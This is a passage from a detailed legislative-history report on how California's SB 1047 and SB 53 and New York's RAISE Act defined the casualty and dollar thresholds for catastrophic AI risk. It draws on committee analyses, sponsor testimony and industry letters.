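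The rewrite also dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term and moved its list into the definition of catastrophic risk. It added exclusions for information publicly accessible in substantially similar form, and for a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Both resemble exclusions in the final SB 1047.

These September changes are harder to date than the change to 50. The floor analysis of the 5 September text, also titled *Senate Third Reading* (2025), lists the equity exclusion under "recent amendments", but that list also includes the $500 million revenue threshold, which was already in the 2 September text. Legislators changed the wording to "single incident" and added the equity exclusion between the July amendments and 5 September. They probably did both on 5 September, because the 2 September text still had the structure of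 the July bill and the 5 September text replaced most of it.

The enacted law defines catastrophic risk twice, with the same figures. The definition for published frameworks and risk assessments refers to "frontier models". The one for whistleblowing refers to "foundation models", a broader term with no minimum of computing power. Whistleblowers must now also have reason to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the protection covers only employees whose work involves critical safety incidents. The engineer with evidence of an 80-victim attack would now be above the harm figure, but she would not be protected if her job had nothing to do with safety.

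The figure also affects one of the duties to report incidents. A critical safety incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the text does not specify whether that harm must itself exceed the figure. A developer might identify a risk that its model would help someone kill hundreds of people with a pathogen. If an attacker then used the model and killed 30, the risk would arguably have materialized, though with fewer deaths than the developer feared. The developer could argue that the catastrophe it had assessed did not happen, but reporting would be safer.

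### No adjustment for inflation

SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million figure every year with consumer prices. Neither the February text of SB 53 nor the enacted one has such a clause, so its $1 billion figure shrinks in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, it will be worth about $744 million in first-year dollars after ten years and about $492 million after twenty-four. Unless the legislature raises the amount, the law will gradually cover smaller financial disasters, while the threshold of 50 people stays the same. The drafters may have thought this acceptable in a disclosure law, or they may have left the clause out of the short whistleblower bill they wrote in February and never returned to it.

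### The RAISE Act's 2025 texts

Throughout 2025, the printed versions of New York's bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or "at least" $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The money clause shares its unusual wording with SB 53's February text. SB 53 required more than one hundred people or more than $1 billion, so harm at exactly those figures would count only under New York's bill.

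Other parts of the New York bill changed before it passed. In July 2025, California's committee staff compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act and wrote that the New York bill required independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The final version, print B, had neither provision. The staff had apparently read an earlier version, since their footnote links to print A of the Assembly bill, A. 6453. They also found that the two bills defined the risks "similarly". That was accurate when they wrote it, but the definitions became less similar a day later, when California lowered its casualty count to 50.

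For the next eight months, the two states had different casualty figures. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June, before California's amendment, and the text kept the figure of one hundred until fourteen weeks after Hochul signed it.

### How New York replaced its definition

The chapter amendment, S. 8828 in the Senate and A. 9449 in the Assembly, did not edit the number in the existing definition. It removed the whole article, including the term "critical harm", and put in a new one built on SB 53's "catastrophic risk". New York thus took over several changes at once:

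| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | One hundred or more | More than 50 |
| Money | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What the money measures | Damages to rights in money or property | Damage to, or loss of, property |
| Harms that count together | No single-incident limit | Harm from a single incident |
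| Fall in share values | No express exclusion | Does not count |

Only the change in the second row, which halves the threshold for people harmed, makes New York's definition broader. The monetary test became slightly narrower, since exactly $1 billion no longer qualifies, losses in share value no longer count, and related incidents are no longer added together.

New York's figure went from 100 people to more than 50 in a single step, as part of a definition that California had enacted six months earlier. City & State reported that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, which also suggests that the figure came from California. New York's legislators had to agree to 50, but nothing in the successive texts suggests that they worked it out themselves. Any reason for choosing 50 over 100 would have to come from Sacramento in the first half of July 2025.

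Further changes in either state would need new legislation. California would need a separate bill, because the Secretary of State filed SB 53 as a law on 29 September 2025.

### One attack under five texts

Suppose a model, acting with no meaningful human oversight, attacks the computers of a hospital network. Ventilators and drug pumps fail. The attack kills or seriously injures 68 people and causes $700 million in property damage. Assume that the developer and model are covered, that the hospitals count as critical infrastructure, and that all of this happens in one incident.

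Under SB 1047, the attack qualifies because $700 million is above the $500 million threshold, so a court would not have to decide whether 68 victims are "mass casualties".

The attack does not qualify under SB 53 as it stood on 8 July 2025. The text requires either a count of more than 100 or damage of more than $1 billion, and the attack has a count of 68 and causes $700 million in damage. It reaches roughly 70 percent of each threshold, but the definition has no method for adding the two together.

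The RAISE Act as passed gives the same result, since 68 is below 100 and $700 million is below $1 billion. Both laws in their present form cover the attack regardless of the damage, because 68 is more than 50.

The table adds cases at or near the thresholds. Each is again a single autonomous cyberattack on a hospital network. Where a case lists only one kind of harm, the other is negligible.

| Harm | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended |
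|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 people and $700 million | Yes, by damage | No | No | Yes, by people |
| $700 million only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exactly 50 people | Depends on "mass casualties" | No | No | No |
| 51 people | Depends on "mass casualties" | No | No | Yes |
| Exactly 100 people | Depends on "mass casualties" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The row for $700 million in damage alone shows how much coverage of the hospital attack depends on its victims. If the network's backup systems had kept every patient safe, SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but neither present law would. The lower count of people doesn't change the threshold for purely financial harm, which has been $1 billion since SB 53 first included a figure.

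No version since SB 1047 covers an attack with exactly 50 victims, but both laws cover one with 51. The RAISE Act as passed covered an attack with exactly 100 victims and SB 53's July text did not, although most summaries gave the two bills the same figure. Damage of exactly $1 billion is the only case in the table that New York covered in 2025 and does not cover now. The difference could matter if, after an attack, a developer and a regulator disputed a total made up of several hundred insurance claims.

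The count of 68 is also uncertain, because neither California's definition nor the rest of SB 53 explains what makes an injury "serious". For example, 45 of the victims might have died or suffered brain damage when their equipment failed, while the other 23 were patients whose operations the hospitals postponed for a week. Some of those 23 would have got worse, but doctors might disagree about how many, or about whether the delay was to blame. Both laws would cover the attack if at least six of them counted, but not if only five did, because the total would then be exactly 50. Under the old figure of one hundred, the question would not have mattered, because the attack would have fallen short even with all 23 included.

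## What the committee analyses say about the figures

Three long committee analyses discuss the harm figures. Senate staff analyzed SB 1047 in April 2024, and staff of the Assembly's privacy committee analyzed SB 1047 in June 2024 and SB 53 in July 2025. In all three, staff cited the size of the required harm as evidence that the bill was narrow. They did not explain why the threshold should be $500 million, 100 people or 50 people, although they explained several other numbers in the same bills, once with detailed arithmetic.

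### "Potential carnage"

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, asked members to note how much computing power a model needed before the bill covered it, and how much harm it had to be able to enable. It said that only a handful of companies could reach the computing threshold, and that the "level of potential carnage" required was "substantial". "Carnage" does not fit the list of harms that followed very well, since two of the three specific harms were defined by sums of money.

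Staff examined the computing threshold much more closely than the harm figure. They included Wiener's explanation that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on current models had found warning signs, so he thought developers should start testing for hazardous capabilities above 10^26. Staff also included an industry coalition's complaint that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. They added their own criticism, asking who would decide which performance benchmarks counted as "commonly used", and Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. They included no explanation from him for the $500 million figure and described its size only as "substantial".

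Much of the analysis concerns whether AI could cause a disaster. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, had called the threats imaginary. Staff replied by citing a public statement in which AI researchers and executives rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That is a reason to worry about very large harms, but it doesn't help anyone choose between $100 million, $500 million and $5 billion, because extinction is far worse than all of them.

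Staff also thought the bill used "reasonable" in too many places and that its rules on which outside guidance developers had to follow were arguably too vague. They did not criticize "mass casualties" as vague. Yet a developer that wanted the exemption then in the bill had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. For weapons, that meant ruling out mass casualties without knowing how many casualties the phrase required.

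### The Future of Life Institute's objection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 includes one direct challenge to the $500 million threshold, from a supporter of the bill. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, called the threshold "remarkably high" in a letter the committee excerpted. The institute also said the threshold would be very hard to assess in preliminary testing.

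A test might show that a model can find security flaws in the software that runs a power grid, but it can't show how much an attack would cost. That depends on which grid the attacker picks, how quickly the operators notice and how long the power stays off. Two competent teams could watch the same test, and one could estimate the damage at $200 million and the other at $2 billion. The institute thought a developer should assess and reduce the risk in either case.

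The institute also found the list of harms inconsistent because property damage counted for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes but not for CBRN weapons. It asked Wiener to remove the $500 million threshold from the cyberattack and criminal-conduct clauses and to count property damage in the weapons clause.

Removing the threshold would have made the bill much broader. At the time, the criminal-conduct clause covered any Penal Code violation that a model committed autonomously and that caused at least $500 million in damage. Without that condition, the ability to shoplift might have counted as a hazardous capability, and the bill restricted the training and release of models with such capabilities. A description such as "serious damage" could have excluded petty crimes without requiring a precise forecast, but the excerpt contains no such proposal.

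Staff did not respond to the objection. Their next paragraph gives Wiener's general argument that nobody knows what future models will be able to do, so the largest ones need reasonable guardrails. The institute had more success with its letter's request for independent audits of developers. Staff wrote that such audits "may be critical", and by June the bill required them starting in 2028.

SB 1047 never met either of the institute's requests about harm. Legislators kept the $500 million figure in both clauses, although the June amendments let an attack also qualify by causing mass casualties. This made testing easier in some cases, because a developer who expected many deaths no longer had to estimate the damage in dollars. But the same amendments removed the margin for models that came close to a hazardous capability, so the dollar estimate mattered more than before when the harm was purely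 financial.

SB 53 later met the request about weapons by applying its money figure to every danger on its list, as New York's amended law also does. For cyberattacks and crimes, SB 53 doubled the sum, moving it in the opposite direction from the institute's request. The letter may not have influenced the change for weapons, since applying one pair of figures to every danger is also simpler to draft.

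### How Assembly staff treated the other numbers

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) for the hearing on 18 June. They said they would not cover the same ground as the Senate committee and would concentrate on explaining their own committee's amendments. They reprinted several pages of the Senate analysis on the risks of AI but left out the passage about carnage and the institute's objection, so an Assembly member who read only this document would not have known that a supporter of the bill had challenged the $500 million figure.

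Like the Senate staff, they defended the bill by pointing to the size of the harm. They wrote that its requirements were "not onerous" and that it would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases" involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or "massive economic damages".

The committee analyses were far more critical of the computing-power thresholds, including the one for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model additional training. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a new model. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible.

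Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining by other people. They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, saying that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's own guidance said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives 65 million:

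13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

On these figures, someone could start to change a model's behavior with one 65-millionth of its training data, while the bill's threshold was close to a third of the original computing power. Comparing data with computing power is rough, but the gap is so large that the staff's point still holds.

They also questioned whether 10^26 would remain the right threshold for new models. Smaller models might become dangerous as training methods improved, or models of that size might prove harmless. Their solution was to let a state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027.

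Staff did not give the $500 million figure comparable scrutiny. They did not estimate the cost of a major cyberattack, compare the figure with past disasters or ask whether it might need revising for any reason other than inflation.

### The addition of "mass casualties"

The June analysis explains the committee's amendments under eleven headings, but none of the explanations mentions the addition of "mass casualties" to the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. The bill had alternated between "critical harm" and "hazardous capability", and the analysis says only that using "critical harm" throughout simplifies the language. The "mass casualties" amendment might also belong under the last heading, "Various language changes", which has a single sentence about clarifying the bill's scope and requirements.

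This change let a disaster that caused mass casualties qualify even if the damage was below $500 million, so it was more than a clarification. Staff did not define "mass casualties", even though they were adding it to two more clauses and had quoted a dictionary definition of "refrain" to show that the existing text might not ban the release of a dangerous model.

One example in the committee analyses may explain the amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection criticized the bill's old exemption by describing an autonomous robot that stabs people. Even without the exemption, the bill probably wouldn't have covered the robot, because the text then in print required $500 million in damage from autonomous conduct, and stabbings do very little damage to property.

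The example of the robot stabbing people makes sense only if the victims count in their own right, which the amendment allowed if there were enough of them. Staff may have noticed the gap while working on the exemption, or they may have assumed that any definition of a catastrophe should count the dead and injured. Both explanations are guesses, because the analysis does not connect the robot to the amendment.

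The analysis ends its discussion of the amendments by listing six matters that Wiener had agreed to keep working on, including penalties, whistleblowers and the exemption for available information. The harm figure is not among them, which suggests that the committee had no open dispute with him about the $500 million. The list does not explain why the committee's members found the amount acceptable.

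### "Only the most dire situations"

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the hearing on 16 July, comes closest to giving a rationale. Staff first cited the advice of the working group Newsom had convened after his veto, which was that policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. "To that end," staff wrote, the bill defined catastrophic risk with its figures of more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. They added that this "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations".

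Marginal risk does not determine either figure, because it concerns how much difference a model makes, while the harm figure concerns how large the harm is. Suppose a model gives a beginner the expert help he needs to release a toxin that kills 40 people. If he would have failed with a search engine, the model made all the difference, yet the attack is below the figure. An experienced chemist might kill 400 people with a method he already knew, after asking a model to correct the spelling in his notes. That attack is above the figure, although the model added nothing to it.

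Other parts of the definition deal with the chemist by requiring that the developer's model materially contribute to the harm and that the incident involve a dangerous capability. Staff then defended the list of dangerous capabilities, arguing that each had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This is a sensible reason for the list, but it would hold equally well if the figure were 20 people or 1,000.

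The evidence staff gave about the dangers has the same limitation. They described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in under six hours. Both suggest that AI could help an attacker, but as staff described them, neither includes an estimate of how many people an attack would hurt.

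Staff also summarized SB 1047 for comparison. The summary includes the earlier bill's computing threshold, training-cost threshold and penalties, but not its harm figure. A legislator would not have learned from it that SB 53 doubled the money figure and used a number in place of "mass casualties".

### The unexplained change to 50

The amendments printed at the end of the same document lowered the "high threshold" that staff described from 100 to 50. Staff did not mention the change in their discussion of the amendments.

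The opening summary describes seven changes, covering capability thresholds, company revenue, shutdown disclosures, urgent incident reports, annual public summaries, audits and penalties. A longer comment discusses them in detail. The halving appears in neither place, so it falls by default under what staff called "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". That is a poor description of a change that extends the bill to an attack with 70 victims.

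Staff gave reasons for other amendments in the same package that involved numbers:

| Amendment in July 2025 | Reason staff gave |
|---|---|
| Main duties apply only above $100 million in annual revenue | To avoid burdening startups; Anthropic had recently mentioned the same threshold in its own transparency proposal |
| Yearly audits begin in 2030 | To give the market for AI auditors about four years to develop |
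| Developers report imminent dangers within 24 hours | Law enforcement can respond faster than the Attorney General |
| More than 50 people, instead of more than 100 | None |

Staff wrote that the amendments as a whole would "tighten and strengthen" the bill to increase accountability and public trust. A lower casualty figure fits that aim because it covers more harms, but 75 or 25 would also have fit.

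The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed with a figure of 100. Committee staff used differences between the bills to argue for faster incident reports and for audits. Changing SB 53's figure to 50 created a new difference, so whoever proposed the change was probably not trying to match New York.

Later analyses dealt with a bill that already contained the halved figure. The committee's September analysis covered changes since July, so the halving was outside its scope. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September text kept a sentence from July and updated the figure in it.

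### "Deaths" as shorthand

That sentence was wrong from the start because it counts only deaths. The July analysis gives the definition correctly further on, including serious injuries, so staff evidently shortened the phrase without meaning to change the test. But the sentence is in the synopsis, the part a busy legislator is most likely to read.

The mistake makes the bill look narrower than it is, which fits the impression staff wanted to give when they wrote about "dire situations". In June 2024, staff of the same committee had described SB 1047's critical harms as "resulting in mass casualties or $500 million in damages, as specified". Casualties normally include the injured, so a legislator who read only the summaries might have concluded that California had stopped counting injuries between SB 1047 and SB 53. The June summary also left out that the $500 million figure had never applied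 to weapons, although readers could tell from "as specified" that the definition had more detail.

### What the missing reasons can prove

Staff write these analyses to help committee members decide how to vote, so they mostly cover what is new or disputed. If they don't discuss a figure, it may be because nobody in the committee was arguing about it. That explanation is uncertain, because the Senate staff printed the Future of Life Institute's objection without discussing it.

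The drafters may have had a reason that the committee analyses don't give. For example, one of the bill's sponsors might have studied the cost of past cyberattacks, settled on $500 million and explained the choice to Wiener's office by phone. Committee staff could then have copied the figure into their analysis without hearing the explanation.

The analyses are better evidence of what legislators had in front of them. The members who approved SB 53 on 16 July had a document of more than fifty pages that changed the figure from 100 to 50 without explanation. Someone may have explained the change in person, but the members did not need a written reason to vote for it.

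Staff of other committees may have recorded more. The Assembly Judiciary Committee was due to consider SB 1047 after the privacy committee, and bills that cost the state money also go to an appropriations committee, whose staff concentrate on the cost. The Judiciary Committee's staff are less likely to have explained SB 53's change to 50, because that committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 0 before the privacy committee's hearing, when the figure was still 100.

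The July analysis says that "the author has agreed" to the amendments. This shows that Wiener accepted the figure of 50, but the committee, a sponsor, a company or Wiener himself could have proposed it.

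## How authors and sponsors explained the figures

The people who wrote and backed these bills often explained why a law on frontier AI should concern only very large harms, but rarely why the threshold should be $500 million, $1 billion or 100 people. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, came closest to explaining a figure. He told an interviewer in May 2025 that the figure of 100 was part of a compromise, and about three weeks later he told the Assembly that "we had to draw the line somewhere". In California, the closest anyone came was when one of SB 1047's sponsors gave a committee two examples, a statewide blackout and a pandemic. None of the testimony, interviews, press releases or campaign material described below includes a calculation or a past disaster used to set the figures.

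### Why the harms should be large

Wiener presented SB 1047 to the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June 2024. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said developers would have to look for "a concrete risk" that a model could lead to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or to "harm exceeding $500 million". He gave no reason for that figure. He talked for much longer about the $100 million training-cost threshold, which he cited to assure members that the bill would not affect startups.

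Two of the bill's three sponsors then testified. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, a youth movement, warned of "large-scale risks" without mentioning a figure. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action said the bill dealt with "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as a model that could wipe out California's electric grid or cause another global pandemic. A pandemic would cause mass casualties by any definition, and losing the state's grid would presumably cost many times $500 million, so both examples would have fit a bill with a $5 billion figure just as well. Kagan also warned against waiting for an AI version of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, but those accidents differed too much in severity to imply a particular figure.

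Wiener and Kagan were asking for votes that afternoon, more than four months after the $500 million figure first appeared in print. Their testimony shows how they wanted legislators to see the figure, but it is weaker evidence of why Wiener chose it.

Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a web page promoting the bill, does not explain where the $500 million figure came from. It lists cyberattacks and autonomous crime causing that much damage as "extreme risks" and uses the sum to show that the bill was modest. The list also includes the creation of a CBRN weapon but omits the requirement that the weapon cause mass casualties, which makes that part of the bill look broader than it was.

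In the first question from a committee member, Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and now had to deal with the results. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it fits poorly with a high harm figure, because the privacy and social media problems built up over years and across millions of people, and hardly any of them would have met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm.

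New York's sponsors also argued from the worst cases. Pluribus News reported that Bores warned of "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction" in his memo on an early version of the RAISE Act. The memo is useful evidence because Bores wrote it before he had to defend the bill on the floor. But extinction would exceed any figure a legislature might pick, so that warning does not explain the choice of a particular one.

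The Senate sponsor preferred comparisons with cars. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), a statement from the day of the vote, Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags. TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025) quotes him asking whether the state would let automakers sell a car with no brakes. These comparisons support having safety rules, but they don't support a figure of 100. States require brakes and seatbelts because of crashes that mostly kill one or two people at a time, and they don't exempt carmakers whose defects would kill fewer than 100.

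### "We had to draw the line somewhere"

Assemblymember Jake Blumencranz did ask about the number when the Assembly debated the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Both houses passed the bill that day, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). Blumencranz asked Bores to imagine that a model covered by the bill brought down a plane with 87 passengers. He pointed out that this would not be a critical harm, while a crash that killed 110 people would be, and asked how the bill would treat the two.

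Bores first said that common law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that the bill covered what developers had to plan and test for beforehand. He wanted to limit those requirements to the most extreme cases. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. Blumencranz replied that the figure was "not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary". Bores accepted most of this, saying "any time you choose any number, right, you're making a choice", and repeated that the number was meant to indicate extreme cases.

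The families of all 110 victims could also sue under existing liability law, so that law gives no reason to treat the two planes differently. It explains why the bill could leave out some disasters while victims could still seek compensation. A bill with a figure of 50 or 500 could have relied on the same law.

Bores's distinction between planning and liability is more useful than he made it sound. A developer assesses its model before anyone has chosen a flight. If tests suggested that the model could take over an airliner's controls, the developer could not assume that the plane would be small or half empty. It would have to plan for a crash that killed more than 100 people, and the same precautions would protect the 87. The figure would matter only for a danger that could harm a limited number of people, such as a model that could interfere only with a type of commuter plane that has 60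 seats. The RAISE Act as passed would have let a developer leave that danger out of its safety protocol unless several crashes together could injure or kill 100 people, whereas under the amended law the possible crash of one full plane is enough to require including it.

When Blumencranz asked why the figure was 100, Bores explained why the bill had a threshold but not why it used that number. He was answering a skeptical colleague in public just before a vote, and he had little to gain from explaining how the drafters had settled on the figure. His admission that they had simply made a choice still deserves some weight, because it did not help him. A sponsor who had a study or a precedent behind the figure would probably have mentioned it then.

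### The compromise with the AI companies

Bores had said more about the number in *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview released on 20 May 2025. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested a softer bill that would require developers to publish a safety plan but specify less about which risks were unreasonable. Bores replied that the bill was already a compromise and described how he had drafted it.

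He started with the public debate over "last year's regulation", evidently SB 1047, and accepted perhaps 95 percent of the criticisms. He then sent a draft to five or six major AI companies and asked for their red lines. He revised it, sent a new version to five or six companies around December 2024, and revised it again. He said the text had been circulating since about July or August 2024, although he did not publish the bill until March 2025.

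Bores defended the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. He said that tobacco companies should have acted once they knew that smoking caused lung cancer, and that an AI company should act when its own tests predict deaths. He added, "The fact that it's 100 deaths, I think, is part of the compromise."

That sentence, from The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, is the closest any author or sponsor in either state came to explaining how a figure was derived. It suggests that the figure came from bargaining and that Bores would have accepted a lower one. His tobacco comparison also suggests he would have accepted a lower figure, since it would apply to a product that killed far fewer than 100 people. If he is right, the bargaining ended before he published the bill, because every printed version from 2025 has the figure of 100.

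The remark explains little, because Bores did not say what number he began with, who wanted a higher one or what they gave up in return. He may have begun without a number. SB 1047 had only "mass casualties", so a company could have asked him to replace the phrase with something definite, and he could have suggested 100 himself. By saying "I think", he also sounded more like he was describing the bill as a whole than recalling a particular exchange.

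He also had a motive to describe the existing text as full of concessions, because he was resisting one more. But he was speaking while the bill was still changing (the final print is dated 9 June), in a long and technical conversation with someone who had read the definitions closely. His account is therefore better evidence than the floor debate and much better than the press releases. The companies' replies to his drafts could confirm or refute it.

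Bores did not mention a compromise to Blumencranz. The two accounts are compatible, since negotiators also have to draw a line somewhere. But saying that the companies wanted it that way would have been a poor answer to Blumencranz's complaint that the bill ignored a crash with 87 victims.

### The billion dollars

The sponsors said even less about the dollar figures. In autumn 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, Bores wrote in the opinion article *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that cyberattacks "can easily cause over $1b in damages", especially attacks on critical infrastructure. This connects the sum to a kind of event, but he did not name an attack or give its cost. He was also writing to win support for the bill, months after the legislature had passed it with that figure.

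The claim is also in tension with the usual defense of the figure, because if a cyberattack can easily do more than $1 billion of damage, then $1 billion is not a very extreme amount, at least for cyberattacks. The claim gives no reason to prefer New York's $1 billion to SB 1047's $500 million either, since any attack that exceeds the first figure also exceeds the second.

The RAISE Act also only partly covered cyberattacks, which were Bores's best example of billion-dollar damage. It had no separate clause for them. Bores said on the podcast that a critical harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from "automated crime", meaning something already criminal that a model does without meaningful human involvement. He said the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, because AI already posed that risk and "maybe that ship has sailed". An attack that a model carried out by itself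 could still have counted as automated crime, but one that a criminal directed with a model's help would not have, even if it cost $5 billion.

A joint statement from July, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), mentions "severe financial crimes" alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons. People naturally measure theft in dollars, which may be why the bill referred to "rights in money or property". The sponsors did not say how large a theft had to be to count as severe.

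In California, Wiener was defending a figure of $500 million when he testified in June 2024, and he accepted the change from 100 people to 50 thirteen months later. His testimony therefore cannot explain that change or SB 53's $1 billion figure.

### How much of the defense depends on the number

Advocates in both states mainly argued that a high figure confines the bill to extreme cases. Their argument combined several claims, most of which would be just as true with a different number.

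| Claim | Who made it | Would it hold for 50, 100 or 500 people? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill affects only a few very large developers | Wiener, Bores | Yes. Coverage depends on computing power and cost |
| Ordinary accidents do not count | Bores | Yes. The list of dangers excludes them |
| Existing models do not pose these risks | Kagan, Safe Secure AI, Bores | Mostly. It depends on what models can do |
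| No company would want to cause such a harm | Bores | Yes, and for a single death too |
| Developers need not plan for smaller disasters | Bores | Only this one changes with the number |

Supporters mainly used the compute and cost thresholds to explain how narrow the bills were. When Assemblymember Brian Maher asked whether sorting a list of companies in a spreadsheet could lead to penalties for discrimination under the RAISE Act, Bores said no. He explained that the software was not AI, that it was far below the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and that the bill had no clauses on bias. He did not mention the bill's figure of 100 deaths. Outside supporters explained SB 1047 in the same way. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi began his summary with the training-cost thresholds and told anyone below them that, with small exceptions, the law would not apply to them.

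In July 2025, California State Assembly committee staff called SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor", and by September Assembly staff were calling it "much narrower". In between, the committee had halved the casualty figure, which on its own made the bill broader, but other changes, such as the higher revenue threshold, mattered more.

Bores made the second claim after Labenz told him that 100 deaths was not a very high threshold, since about that many people die on American roads every day. Bores answered that the deaths had to come from a CBRN weapon or an automated crime, which is "not a thing that you see every day", but he did not defend the size of the number. The list of dangers already makes the covered events rare. The figure then excludes the smaller ones, such as a chemical attack with 20 victims.

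The third claim could quickly become outdated. Bores said in May 2025 that no company's products reached the threshold as far as he could tell, so the bill would not restrict anything companies were already doing. By November, TechRepublic was reporting OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice create a known biological threat. In his own article that autumn, Bores cited the same MIT classroom exercise as California's committee staff and concluded that such scenarios "are playing out today". He had reassured a technical audience that the bill would place little burden on companies, and he was now telling readers, with the governor's decision pending, that the danger was close. Neither point depends on whether the figure is 50, 100 or 500, because a model that can help make a pathogen contagious enough to kill 50 people can probably help kill thousands.

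The fourth claim would support a much lower figure equally well. Bores said the board of any public company should be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A board would find it at least as hard to object to a policy of not causing ten deaths, or even one.

Bores told Blumencranz that with a figure of one death, a developer would have to plan for almost every way its model could contribute to a killing, and he did not want the bill to require that. This is a good reason for a figure well above one, but it is much less useful for choosing between 50 and 500, because a developer would run much the same tests of whether its model helps with nerve agents in either case. Bores also told the Assembly that an opponent's memo had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. Lowering the figure to 50 would very likely not have required a second.

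Labenz also raised a problem that shows what the figure leaves undecided. He took COVID's death toll as roughly 10 million and supposed that a new model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing something similar:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 expected deaths

The RAISE Act's harm figure applied to the number of deaths a disaster would cause, however unlikely the disaster was. A pandemic that would kill 10 million people was above the figure whether it was set at 50 or 500, and the developer then had to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable", a word the bill did not tie to any probability. The harm figure therefore did not determine how much risk was too much, which was the hard question for the disasters that sponsors talked about most. The exact figure would have mattered a great deal if the bill had limited expected deaths instead. A limit of 50 would have allowed at most a 1 in 200,000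 chance of such a pandemic, while a limit of 500 would have allowed 1 in 20,000.

### The sponsors on the change to fifty

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors had agreed to the rewrite that would lower its casualty figure. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describes the agreed terms, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, the new state office and the $3 million maximum fine, but does not mention the harm figure.

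Gounardes and Bores wanted to show that their law went further than California's, which also used 50. Their law had also lost the ban on risky releases that Bores had defended in May, and comparing it with their original bill would have drawn attention to that loss. But the lower figure was one of the few changes that strengthened the bill. If 100 was a concession to the companies, as Bores suggested on the podcast, he had no reason to resist the lower number in Hochul's draft.

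## What companies, opponents and the two governors asked for

In eight letters about SB 1047 sent to California's politicians between March and September 2024, companies and trade groups asked for changes to developers' duties, liability and the coverage thresholds, but none asked for a different harm figure. Anthropic proposed changes to the definition of critical harm but kept both "mass casualties" and $500 million. Governor Newsom mentioned neither when he vetoed the bill. In New York, the RAISE Act's casualty figure fell from 100 people to more than 50 after Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with California's.

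### The letters on SB 1047

Most of the letter writers opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote first, to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In May, the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, wrote to senators with nine other groups, including the software industry association SIIA (2024). In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) and the AI company OpenAI (2024) each wrote to Wiener, and NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, wrote to Newsom with seven other groups. In September, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic (2024) offered in July to support the bill if legislators amended it. After they made some of the changes it wanted, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

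| Date in 2024 | Writer | Main requests or objections | Comments on the defined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Chamber of Progress | Regulate harmful uses, not developers | Objected to counting abilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model |
| 8 May | SIIA, with CalChamber | Leave the matter to federal agencies | Same objection; also unclear when a model comes "close" to a hazardous capability |
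| 23 July | Anthropic | Enforce the bill mainly after a catastrophe | Keep both measures, drop the catch-all, exclude US military and intelligence operations |
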